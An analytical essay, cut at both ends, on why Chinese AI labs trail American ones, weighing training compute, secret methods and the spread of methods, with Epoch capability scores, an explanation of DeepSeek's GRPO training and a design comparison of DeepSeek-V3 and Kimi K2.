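The clearest counterexample is xAI's Grok 3. Epoch AI estimates that it took 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, about 100 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Grok 3 has an ECI of 138.7, and the March 2025 version of V3 has 136.5. Their 90% intervals overlap, and the difference equals about two months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. With equally good methods and 25-fold yearly growth, the formula predicts a lag of 17 months. The actual scores fit the formula only if DeepSeek got about 60 times as much out of each operation as xAI did.

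One reply is that xAI was a young company that used its compute badly, so its results are weak evidence about the best American developers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out a week after Grok 3 was announced and scored 141.6 with less than a tenth of Grok 3's compute. But comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with DeepSeek's R1, also a reasoning model, only partly closes the gap between the prediction and the results. Anthropic used about eight times as much compute as DeepSeek, which predicts a lag of about eight months, yet the scores were again only about two months apart.

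Large amounts of compute seem to have helped xAI reach the frontier quickly, but they didn't keep it there. The company was founded in 2023, and in July 2025 its Grok 4 had the highest score of any model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 passed it a month later with about an eighth of the training compute, according to Epoch's speculative estimates.

Amazon is another company that has many chips but not the best models. It is one of the five largest owners of AI compute in the world, but Raschka calculates that its open-weight Ergo model is about three months further behind the frontier than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If access to chips determined the ranking, Ergo should be ahead.

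However, Amazon rents much of its capacity to customers, including Anthropic. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion in total. Amazon may have trained a smaller model with less compute than Moonshot used, but nobody has published the training compute of either model. Ergo is therefore weak evidence against the importance of training compute, though it is good evidence against predicting a company's models from its chip holdings.

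### Is compute necessary but not sufficient?

Grok 3 shows that a very large training run is not enough to lead, and evidence from Kaplan suggests that a developer can lead without one. Kaplan reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan adds that public estimates of these models' training compute have usually been too high, and that most of the recent gains in capability have come from algorithmic progress.

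China has enough chips for a run of that size. At the speed assumed earlier, Huawei's Horinger campus alone could perform 10²⁶ operations in about six weeks. A shortage of compute for the final training run therefore can't be the main reason Chinese developers trail Anthropic, unless the chips are much less usable than assumed.

The compute explanation can still be right if the scarce resource is research capacity. A developer with more chips can test more ideas, run more reinforcement learning and generate more training data while also serving its customers. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Lin's complaint was also about research. On this view, part of the American advantage in efficiency comes from compute. Suppose a fivefold advantage in research compute makes the leader's methods 1.6 times as efficient. E would then be 0.625, and at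 25-fold growth the lag would be 7.8 months instead of six. The extra 1.8 months would look like the result of secret methods, even though the leader's additional compute had made those methods possible.

In this form the explanation is plausible, but much harder to test. Outsiders can estimate the compute behind a published model, but they can't see how many failed experiments came before it. This form of the explanation also leads to a different prediction about export controls. If China received millions of advanced chips tomorrow, its developers could start larger training runs within months, but they would need longer to find the methods that American laboratories have learned from years of experiments.

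Leading probably requires a lot of compute, because every company that has held the top ECI score had access to far more of it than a typical Chinese laboratory. But staying within a few months of the leader takes much less. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, and R1, which it built from V3, came out only about four months behind.

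## The case that the lead rests on secret methods

If American developers lead because they know things that Chinese developers don't, the gap should jump whenever an American company finds an important method and keeps it secret, then shrink once others work the method out. American developers should also get better models from the same amount of compute than Chinese developers do.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for this view in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series. He estimated that better algorithms and larger training runs were each raising effective compute about threefold a year, so stolen methods could help China as much as a large number of chips. American laboratories had mostly stopped publishing their best work by then, but Aschenbrenner thought their security was so weak that they would leak key breakthroughs to China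 within one to two years. He urged them to guard their algorithms like defense secrets.

The next major American method appeared three months later, and a Chinese company published a working version of it four months after that.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason before answering, and that scores rose with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning. It did not disclose the algorithm or the problems it trained the model on. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

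*Anthropic の研究* (2026) ("Anthropic's research"), by oaoage, tabulates figures from Kaplan's article that suggest how much the method helped. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, so their pretrained networks were about equally good at predicting text. But on Anthropic's version of the ECI, GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. The 15.5-point gap is more than a year of progress at the frontier's usual pace, though o1 also uses more compute for each answer.

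DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, with a paper that explained how to train such a model. It had started from V3, its existing pretrained network, and used problems whose answers a program could check, mostly in mathematics and coding. The algorithm, called GRPO, has the model answer the same question many times and compares each answer with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward for this answer − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

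Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose the model answers a question 16 times and gets it right four times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer therefore has an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one −0.6, so rare successes have the largest effect on training.

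This step alone produced a model called R1-Zero. It had seen no human examples of reasoning, but its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Its reasoning was hard to read, however, and sometimes switched between languages. DeepSeek fixed this in four steps to make R1:

1. It trained V3's base network on a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning.
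2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It had the resulting model write many solutions and kept about 600,000 good ones. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, and trained the base network again on the whole set.
4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

DeepSeek also reported in the paper that two ideas had not worked well: training a second model to grade each step of the reasoning, and searching through a tree of partial solutions. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 used one or both.

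The gap on the ECI moved as the secrets explanation predicts. The table uses scores from Epoch AI.

| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 11, 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 132.3 | DeepSeek-V2, 125.5 | 6.8 |
| September 12, 2024 | o1-mini, 136.4 | DeepSeek-V2, 125.5 | 10.9 |
| September 19, 2024 | o1-mini, 136.4 | Qwen2.5-72B, 129.3 | 7.2 |
| December 17, 2024 | o1, 142.3 | Qwen2.5-72B, 129.3 | 13.0 |
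| January 20, 2025 | o1, 142.3 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.3 | 3.0 |

The gap nearly doubled between September and December, and R1's release then closed most of it in a day. Part of that drop is due to the original V3, which DeepSeek released in late December but which has no score in this data. A chip shortage is unlikely to explain the delay before R1, because R1 took only about 18% more training compute than V3. DeepSeek may instead have been waiting to finish V3.

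The method stayed secret for about four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, and for longer counting from when OpenAI discovered it. DeepSeek had already put a preview of a reasoning model online on November 20, 69 days after o1-preview. By releasing o1-preview, OpenAI revealed what was probably the most valuable fact, that reinforcement learning on long reasoning worked at all.

### Secrets that lasted longer

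Rivals took much longer to match GPT-4 than to match o1-preview. OpenAI published GPT-4's test results in March 2023 but withheld the model's size, data, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. The next table shows how many months four developers took to come within one ECI point of GPT-4, and how many they took to release a reasoning model that scored at least as high as o1-preview.

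| Developer | Months to match GPT-4 | Months to match o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11.6 (Claude 3 Opus) | 5.4 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Google | 14.4 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 4.3 (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) |
| DeepSeek | 13.8 (DeepSeek-V2) | 4.3 (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Alibaba | 14.8 (Qwen2-72B) | 7.5 (Qwen3-235B) |

Some of these times may be too long, because Epoch has no scores for a few earlier models, including Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. But GPT-4 clearly took longer to match than o1. A company could copy o1 by post-training a network it already had, whereas copying GPT-4 meant learning to run a very large pretraining job and getting the chips for it. Some of the extra time therefore reflects a need for compute.

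Nationality made little difference to how quickly labs caught up with OpenAI in either case. DeepSeek matched GPT-4 about two months after Anthropic did, and it released a reasoning model before Anthropic. OpenAI's secrets gave it a lead over all its rivals, including American ones, so they are a weak explanation for America's lead over China in this period.

Chinese companies took longer to pass OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, which was released in April 2025. xAI passed o3's ECI score after 2.8 months, Google after 7.1, Anthropic after 7.3, and Moonshot, the first Chinese company to do so, after 9.4. The longer delay could mean that o3's training involved know-how that was harder to copy. But Moonshot was only about two months behind Anthropic, and Alibaba had come within 1.5 points of o3 in July 2025.

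A method can also take a long time to reach its full value after it becomes public. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, that the 2024 speed-up in ECI progress was really at OpenAI. Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist thinks this may have been the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving about a year later.

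Epoch's scores partly support this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, scored 7.5 points above the company's previous best, so Anthropic got a large gain from reasoning within about five months of o1-preview. Its best score rose by only 2.2 points over the next five months, then by 6.1 in less than four. If nostalgebraist is right, even a well-funded American company that could read DeepSeek's recipe needed most of a year to get its full benefit. Alternatively, Anthropic's own AI models may have started to speed up its research.

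### How fast methods improve

Ho and colleagues' estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, used in the lag calculations above, comes from a simple model:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is a model's capability and F is its training compute. The number k determines how much capability a given increase in compute adds, and b represents the quality of the methods. To find k, Ho and colleagues looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within a generation, Meta used the same methods and data for models of different sizes, so differences in capability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. They then calculated b for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier:

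e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

A developer could reach the same capability a year later with about a sixth of the compute. Better methods account for slightly more than half of the best models' progress, which totaled 0.55 units a year.

The estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k. The three Llama generations give gains of fivefold, fourfold and 20-fold a year, and the full range runs from no gain to 50-fold. The estimate also counts any improvement that doesn't come from training compute, including better data and methods that everyone knows about.

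Kaplan claims that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains. He gives 10²⁶ operations as an upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and this figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. A reply on the same page notes that because the limit covers only "most" models, Anthropic's largest, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

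The pretraining losses in Kaplan's article support the claim for 2024 and 2025. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's index rose from 130 to 133 and then to 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a clearly better pretrained network than o3 (a loss of 0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 to o3's 149. These comparisons show that post-training mattered a great deal, but they don't separate the effect of better post-training methods from that of the extra compute used for reinforcement learning and long reasoning.

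Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its peers, though it can't see their data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs"). Since June, Anthropic has wanted regulation of large developers to start at 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶, a change McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. This suggests the belief is sincere but doesn't show that it is correct.

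### Why a regression gave the credit to compute

Mertens and colleagues' regression, by contrast, attributes 80% to 90% of frontier performance to compute. The two results conflict less than they seem to.

The estimates of how fast methods improve are similar. Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold gain from shared methods between their first and last periods, whose midpoints are about 20 months apart. That is about 3.4-fold a year, well within Ho and colleagues' range. The difference is in how much compute grew. Mertens and colleagues compared two models released 19 months apart and estimated that the later one took 5,000 times as much compute, or about 200-fold growth a year. Sevilla and Roldán estimated in 2024 that the training compute of notable models was growing only 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, with methods improving 3.4-fold a year, compute would account for a little over half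 of the combined gain.

The regression also leaves out reasoning models, so it treats GPT-4.5 as the best model of early 2025. On the ECI, GPT-4.5 scored 137.2, below DeepSeek-R1 at 139.3 and o1 at 142.3, which both came out earlier. GPT-4.5 was unusually large, and methods mattered much more for the models that beat it. Kaplan's statement also covers 2026, while the regression's data end in March 2025.

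Some of the remaining difference comes from definitions. In the regression, an improvement specific to one model counts as neither shared progress nor a company's advantage, but Kaplan presumably counts it as algorithmic progress.

The growth of reinforcement learning since 2024 makes Kaplan's account more relevant to today's models. But that account, like the regression, explains why models have improved over time, not why one country is ahead.

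### Methods that work better at scale

Some methods save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small network, one or several at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested produced less than a tenfold gain.

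The researchers found larger gains when they compared networks of different sizes. They trained transformers, the design behind almost all current language models, and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. A transformer needed about an eighth of the compute an LSTM did to reach an easy target for predicting text, and only 1/29 to reach a harder one. They estimate that at the scale of 2017 training runs, an LSTM would have needed about 77 times as much compute as a transformer.

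The other change that mattered more at scale was how developers divide compute between parameters and training data. DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study found that earlier models were trained on too little data for their size, and the resulting inefficiency grows in larger runs.

Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. The two changes together made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. However, their largest network had only 29 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate a long way to get results for modern training runs. They also tested few recent methods. A critical reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists many techniques in DeepSeek's and Moonshot's published models that the experiments left out.

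Both of the big changes were public. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and DeepMind published the Chinchilla results in 2022. The study therefore provides little evidence of how much American companies gain from secrets, but it suggests that secrets and compute are complements, meaning that each helps a company more if it has the other.

Suppose a method multiplies efficiency by 1.5 at 10²⁵ operations and by 3 at 10²⁶. A leader with 10²⁶ operations then has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁶, and a follower with 10²⁵ has 1.5 × 10²⁵. The leader's advantage is 20-fold, although it has only ten times the compute and both companies know the method. If the leader kept the method secret, its advantage would be 30-fold. Stealing the method would cut that to 20-fold, which is still more than the tenfold difference in compute.

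Such methods are also harder to discover without a lot of compute, because a developer has to test them at many scales to learn how much they help (Forethought, *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*). Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the speed of software progress as proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, a company with five times the research compute and the same labor would improve its methods about twice as fast. The exponents are assumptions, so the factor of two is only illustrative.

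Growth in compute can also make methods look better than they are. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that companies measure efficiency by calculating how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's model. If this year's training run was larger, the result includes gains that would not have appeared at last year's scale. In an example with invented numbers, Davidson calculates a gain of about threefold this way and 2.5-fold with compute held constant. If Anthropic measures progress this way, Kaplan's statement credits methods with some gains that came from increased compute.

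### Does fast progress mean secret progress?

Methods can improve quickly without being secret. The main evidence against lasting secrets is that several American companies are close together at the frontier. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models in late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of one another, or a little over four months of progress. The models came from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. If one company had a large secret advantage, it should have been much further ahead.

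By December 2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI had each released a model that scored above every Chinese one. If secrets explain this, all four companies must have known methods that no Chinese company knew. They could have discovered the same things separately or learned them from one another, perhaps by hiring each other's staff. A simpler explanation is that all four had more compute.

The compute needed to match existing models is also falling quickly. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a central estimate lower than the figure in its title, forecasting that the compute needed to reach a given capability will fall about 20-fold in the next year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. At the 20-fold rate, a follower could match a six-month-old model with less than a quarter of the compute.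 Followers could hardly reduce their compute that fast if they had no access to the leaders' improvements, though distillation might give them some of the benefit without the methods.

Supporters of the secrets explanation can reply that the most useful knowledge is in data and engineering, and never appears in papers. Companies act as if they have valuable secrets. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described it as "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying he hesitated before publishing the company's perplexity figures because they would give competitors a clearer picture of its position.

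A secret method that reduces the compute needed for training may also last longer than one like o1's, because rivals can't see the result. Anyone could see that o1 was better at mathematics, but until December 2026 outsiders overestimated how much compute Anthropic was using, so they had less reason to look for whatever made its training efficient.

Much of the progress does seem to come from data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public datasets and public model designs from 2019 to 2025. Newer data improved efficiency 12-fold, while newer designs improved it only 3.7-fold. They think that design work was valuable mainly because it made larger training runs possible, and that careful data selection may matter less for large models.

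That experiment supports only half of the reply, because it shows that knowledge about data is valuable but used only public data and designs, so much of this knowledge does become public. The two gains multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, compared with Ho and colleagues' sixfold. Secrets could explain some of the difference. So could post-training, which Patel and Han did not study, or methods that work better at scale, which their largest runs, at only 10¹⁹ operations, may have been too small to show.

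### How long would the secrets have to last?

We can estimate how much of the lag secrets could cause by assuming that both countries have equal compute and that every new method reaches China after the same delay. Chinese methods are then as good as American ones were that long ago. But the lag is shorter than the delay, because American companies also used less compute back then:

lag = delay × ln(yearly growth in efficiency) / ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

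The table assumes that efficiency grows sixfold a year and uses the two growth rates for effective compute from the previous section.

| Delay before a method spreads | Lag at 25-fold growth | Lag at tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 months | 3.1 months |
| 8 months | 4.5 months | 6.2 months |
| 12 months | 6.7 months | 9.3 months |

Secret methods could explain the whole six-month lag of mid-2026 only if they stayed secret for about eight to eleven months. OpenAI kept o1's recipe secret for about half that long after the release. Rivals took more than eleven months to match GPT-4, but they also needed time to get the compute. If methods typically stay secret for four months, secrecy accounts for at most two to three months of the lag, and less if Chinese labs learn some of the methods immediately from published papers.

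## The case that methods spread quickly

If methods spread quickly, the lag should be short and fairly stable. Followers should reach each level at about the same time, because they learn from the same sources, and the gap should be largest where the leaders disclose least.

### How a method reaches other laboratories

Methods spread most directly through papers and technical reports. Raschka writes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 (July 2026) uses essentially the same LatentMoE design as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The design compresses some of a network's largest layers to make the model cheaper to run. Chinese rivals also read each other's papers. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) cites Moonshot's report on Kimi K3, published less than two months earlier. The citation shows how quickly these reports circulate, though it doesn't prove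 that DeepSeek copied anything.

Companies can build on each other's open-weight models. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of its own model, R1. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. Open weights also give researchers a common model for experiments. Nathan Lambert, who helps build the American open model Olmo, writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Interconnects, 2026) that researchers in both countries used to experiment on Meta's Llama models but now use Qwen by default.

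Staff take knowledge with them when they change employers. In December 2025, Tencent appointed Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, as its chief AI scientist. But these moves may help the United States more than China. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for prices. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Lambert adds that Silicon Valley researchers commonly discuss technical secrets with friends from other companies after work, which spreads methods among American laboratories first. Methods also spread among Chinese companies when staff move between them, and ChinaTalk has described DeepSeek as a training ground for talent.

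Shared software also spreads methods. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025, its announcement, *Kimi K2*, recommended four existing programs for running the model, including vLLM, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. Once someone adds a new network design to such a program, other developers can use the design without coding it themselves.

Finally, a developer can reveal something valuable just by showing that a result is possible. Ho calls this a "four minute mile" effect, and gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team had built a rival, RoseTTAFold, knowing only the broad outline of DeepMind's design. On one measure of accuracy, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. Ho has also heard, though only by word of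 mouth, that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's o1 within about two weeks of its announcement. If so, Anthropic spent most of the five months between that announcement and the release of its own reasoning model on something other than working out the method.

### Three Chinese inventions

Methods also flow out of China, and three of the best-known ones come from DeepSeek.

The first is multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model in May 2024. A language model uses attention to draw on earlier parts of a text. To avoid repeating calculations, it stores several lists of numbers for every earlier token, which take up a lot of memory in a long conversation. MLA instead stores one compressed list per token and reconstructs what it needs from that.

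DeepSeek also developed a fine-grained version of the mixture of experts, a design that Google researchers had applied to language models in 2017. Each layer contains many networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token, so DeepSeek-V3 uses only a small fraction of its parameters at a time. DeepSeek made the experts smaller and more numerous, which gives the router more possible combinations, and added a shared expert that processes every token.

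The third invention is GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek first published in February 2024 and later used to train R1. Earlier algorithms trained a second network to estimate how well the model should do. GRPO saves memory and compute by using the average reward for a group of answers instead.

American developers have used at least some of this work. The research institute Ai2 trained its November 2025 Olmo 3 reasoning models with a modified version of GRPO. Companies that build on Chinese open weights, as Cursor did, also get the network design. Raschka compares the way Nvidia's LatentMoE compresses layers to DeepSeek's MLA. Moonshot may therefore have adopted an American design that was partly inspired by a Chinese one, though Raschka does not claim that Nvidia got the idea from DeepSeek.

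OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their models' designs, so nobody outside those companies knows how much they have taken from Chinese papers. Ho thinks the companies do learn from those papers, pointing out that large laboratories still follow the academic literature.

### From DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K2

The best-documented case of a method spreading is Moonshot's use of DeepSeek-V3's design. DeepSeek published V3's weights and technical report in late December 2024. In February 2025, Moonshot released Moonlight, a small model with a similar design, and in July it released the much larger Kimi K2. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao et al., 2025), the model's technical report, compares the two designs line by line.

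| Feature | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Attention | MLA | MLA |
| Experts used per token | 8, plus 1 shared | 8, plus 1 shared |
| Experts to choose from | 256 | 384 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |
| Layers without separate experts | 3 | 1 |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |

Liu, an engineer at Moonshot, explained why the company kept V3's structure for K2 and adjusted only a few settings. Moonshot had tested many alternative designs before training K2, and none beat V3's. It was already making the model larger and changing the training procedure, so it did not want to add an unproven design as well.

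Most of those adjustments were meant to get a better model at about the same cost. In Moonshot's small-scale trials, choosing from 384 experts instead of 256 gave the same accuracy with about 13% less training compute. The extra experts take up more memory, so Moonshot saved some elsewhere by halving the number of attention heads from 128, which carry out attention in parallel within each layer. Keeping all 128 would have reduced the model's prediction error by only about 1%, but raised the compute needed to process very long texts by 83%.

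The largest new element was the optimizer, the rule that decides how to adjust the parameters after each batch of text. Moonshot used Muon, which the US-based researcher Keller Jordan had published in 2024. Moonshot had found that models learned more from the same data with Muon than with the standard optimizer. But in a medium-sized trial, some of the numbers that control attention grew past 1,000, which can ruin a training run. Moonshot's fix, called QK-Clip, shrinks the parameters that produce these numbers whenever one of them passes 100. K2 then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in error.

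Moonshot also got more out of its training data by having a language model rewrite it. In one test, an early version of K2 answered 28.9% of factual questions correctly after training on ten rewritten copies of a set of articles, compared with 23.8% after training on the originals ten times. Finally, *Kimi K2* describes a new system for generating examples in which a model uses software tools.

Chinese laboratories get less from DeepSeek than some accounts suggest. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports a view that DeepSeek supplies a base model close to the frontier and other Chinese companies close the remaining gap through post-training. For K2, however, Moonshot copied V3's design but pretrained its own network, using almost as much compute as V3 took. It also ran many experiments before deciding that it had little to improve in the design.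 DeepSeek's openness probably helped Moonshot avoid some expensive mistakes, but Moonshot still needed the compute for the main training run.

The process took between six and seven months, from V3's publication to K2's release. If American methods took seven months to reach Chinese models, the formula at the end of the previous section would give a lag of about four months at 25-fold growth, even with equal compute. American companies disclose far less than DeepSeek, so their methods may take longer to spread.

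The exchange of methods has continued since K2. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, from November 2026, replaces 24 of Kimi K3's attention layers with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which DeepSeek had used in V3.2 eleven months earlier. For each new token, these layers draw on at most 2,048 earlier tokens instead of the whole text. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash combines attention designs from Moonshot and DeepSeek with another DeepSeek component that changes how information passes between layers.

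### How closely do the Chinese laboratories bunch?

Epoch AI's scores from June 2026 allow a test of the second prediction. The table shows when each of the four main Chinese laboratories first released a model with an ECI of at least 146, and when it first released one with an ECI of at least 149.

| Laboratory | Reached 146 | Reached 149 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | November 6, 2025 (Kimi K2 Thinking) | April 20, 2026 (Kimi K2.6) |
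| DeepSeek | December 1, 2025 (V3.2) | April 24, 2026 (V4 Pro) |
| Z.ai | February 11, 2026 (GLM-5) | April 7, 2026 (GLM-5.1) |
| Alibaba | February 16, 2026 (Qwen 3.5 Plus) | March 31, 2026 (Qwen 3.6 Plus) |

All four laboratories passed a score of 146 within 102 days of one another, and 149 within 24 days. Alibaba was the last to reach 146 but the first to reach 149. By late April, their best models were within 1.7 points of each other, which is about six weeks of progress at the frontier's usual pace.

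The leading American companies were further apart than the four Chinese laboratories. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic took 166 days to all pass a score of 146 and 109 days to all pass 149. In mid-June 2026, Google's best model was six points behind OpenAI's, while the Chinese laboratories were within 3.5 points of each other.

These results depend somewhat on the chosen score levels. Kimi K2 Thinking barely passed 146, and with a level of 147 the Chinese laboratories would have been 87 days apart instead of 102. Each score also has a 90% interval about ten points wide, so the order of the four companies in April is essentially unknown.

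Other sources also describe many competing developers. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and a fifth developer's model, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, as comparable in intelligence to leading closed models. China Daily wrote in October that a growing number of Chinese developers were matching DeepSeek's advances.

The Chinese models' scores are further apart on some specialized work. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 21.4% and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored 20.3%, but Kimi K3 scored 13.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 6.9%. V4 Pro was several months older than the first two, but Kimi K3 came out only about a month before GLM-5.3. American models varied at least as much, from 38.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 22.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

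The close bunching is consistent with methods spreading quickly, and the shared designs are direct evidence that methods do spread between these companies. But the compute explanation also predicts bunching if Chinese laboratories all have similar amounts of compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train and Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴, less than a twofold difference. The bunching is also mostly evidence of how quickly methods spread within China. Lambert thinks the deliberate sharing among Chinese companies helps them agree on standards faster than American ones can. Methods could spread within China in weeks and still take much longer to arrive from the United States.

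### Did the lag grow as American companies published less?

American companies have become more secretive since 2023. Google, for example, followed OpenAI in hiding its models' raw reasoning. If Chinese developers depended mainly on American papers, the lag should have grown, but it has stayed below ten months since mid-2025, after reaching 14 months in 2024. In February 2026, Lambert thought the gap between open and closed models was holding steady at about six months. A few months later, Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) called it surprising that the closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their developers had.

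SemiAnalysis finds that open models are catching up faster. It divides the history of language models into three eras, each beginning when a leading company makes a major advance. Others then reverse-engineer the advance and close the gap. Open models took about 17 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.5 months to match o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, so the time roughly halved with each era.

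The pattern is striking, but it rests on three cases, each measured on different benchmarks. Meta, an American company, made the first open model to catch up. Starting the last era with GPT-5.2, which did better than Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis' own tests, would give six months instead of 4.8.

The speed of progress is a better test of whether the American lead comes from the slow spread of methods or from compute. If copying a method always takes the same time, faster American progress should widen the gap in points but leave the lag in months unchanged. If the lead comes from compute, faster progress should shorten the lag. When progress nearly doubled in speed in 2024, the lag fell sharply. This supports the compute explanation, although reasoning models may have been easier to copy than GPT-4.

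The third prediction, that gaps are larger where the leaders disclose least, has mixed support. Lambert expects open models to stay close in coding, where public code is plentiful and a computer can check the results. According to Interconnects, the closed companies will probably do best on office work, because they can train on data rivals can't download about how customers use tools such as Claude Code.

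Cybersecurity is a harder case. Kimi K3 did not achieve a full exploit on any of the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, while the leading American models did so on 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Claude's public answers gave Moonshot little to learn from because Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests. That is plausible for Kimi K3, but it doesn't fit GLM-5.2, which was less far behind in cybersecurity (about four months) than overall (six months).

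Chinese companies may soon disclose less, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max. But closed Chinese models have not yet visibly slowed the spread of methods. Alibaba's best models have been closed since mid-2024, according to Ho, and the other three laboratories were still keeping pace with it in April 2026. Closing the weights matters less if a company keeps publishing its methods, since Moonshot needed only V3's design, not its parameters. Some companies have also become more open, including Baidu, which dropped its commitment to closed models after R1 and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

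A change of policy at DeepSeek or Moonshot would matter more, because other companies use so many of their designs. Funding difficulties could force such a change. Interconnects expected them to begin for Chinese open-weight developers as early as late 2026 and to affect their models three to nine months later. If the four laboratories diverge in capability in 2027, reduced sharing could be one cause, but so could unequal access to chips.

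### Distillation

Distillation complicates all of these tests, because it can shorten the lag without giving the follower the leader's methods or compute. It could also produce bunching if several companies learn from the same American model. In early 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese startup, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, DeepSeek's share of about 150,000 exchanges was too small to matter much. MiniMax's 13 million and Moonshot's 3.4 million could together have provided 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve post-training noticeably. Ho tentatively estimates that distillation can make a follower's compute several times as effective. A threefold gain would shorten the lag by about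 four months at 25-fold growth. But distillation can't replace reinforcement learning, in which a model must learn from its own attempts.

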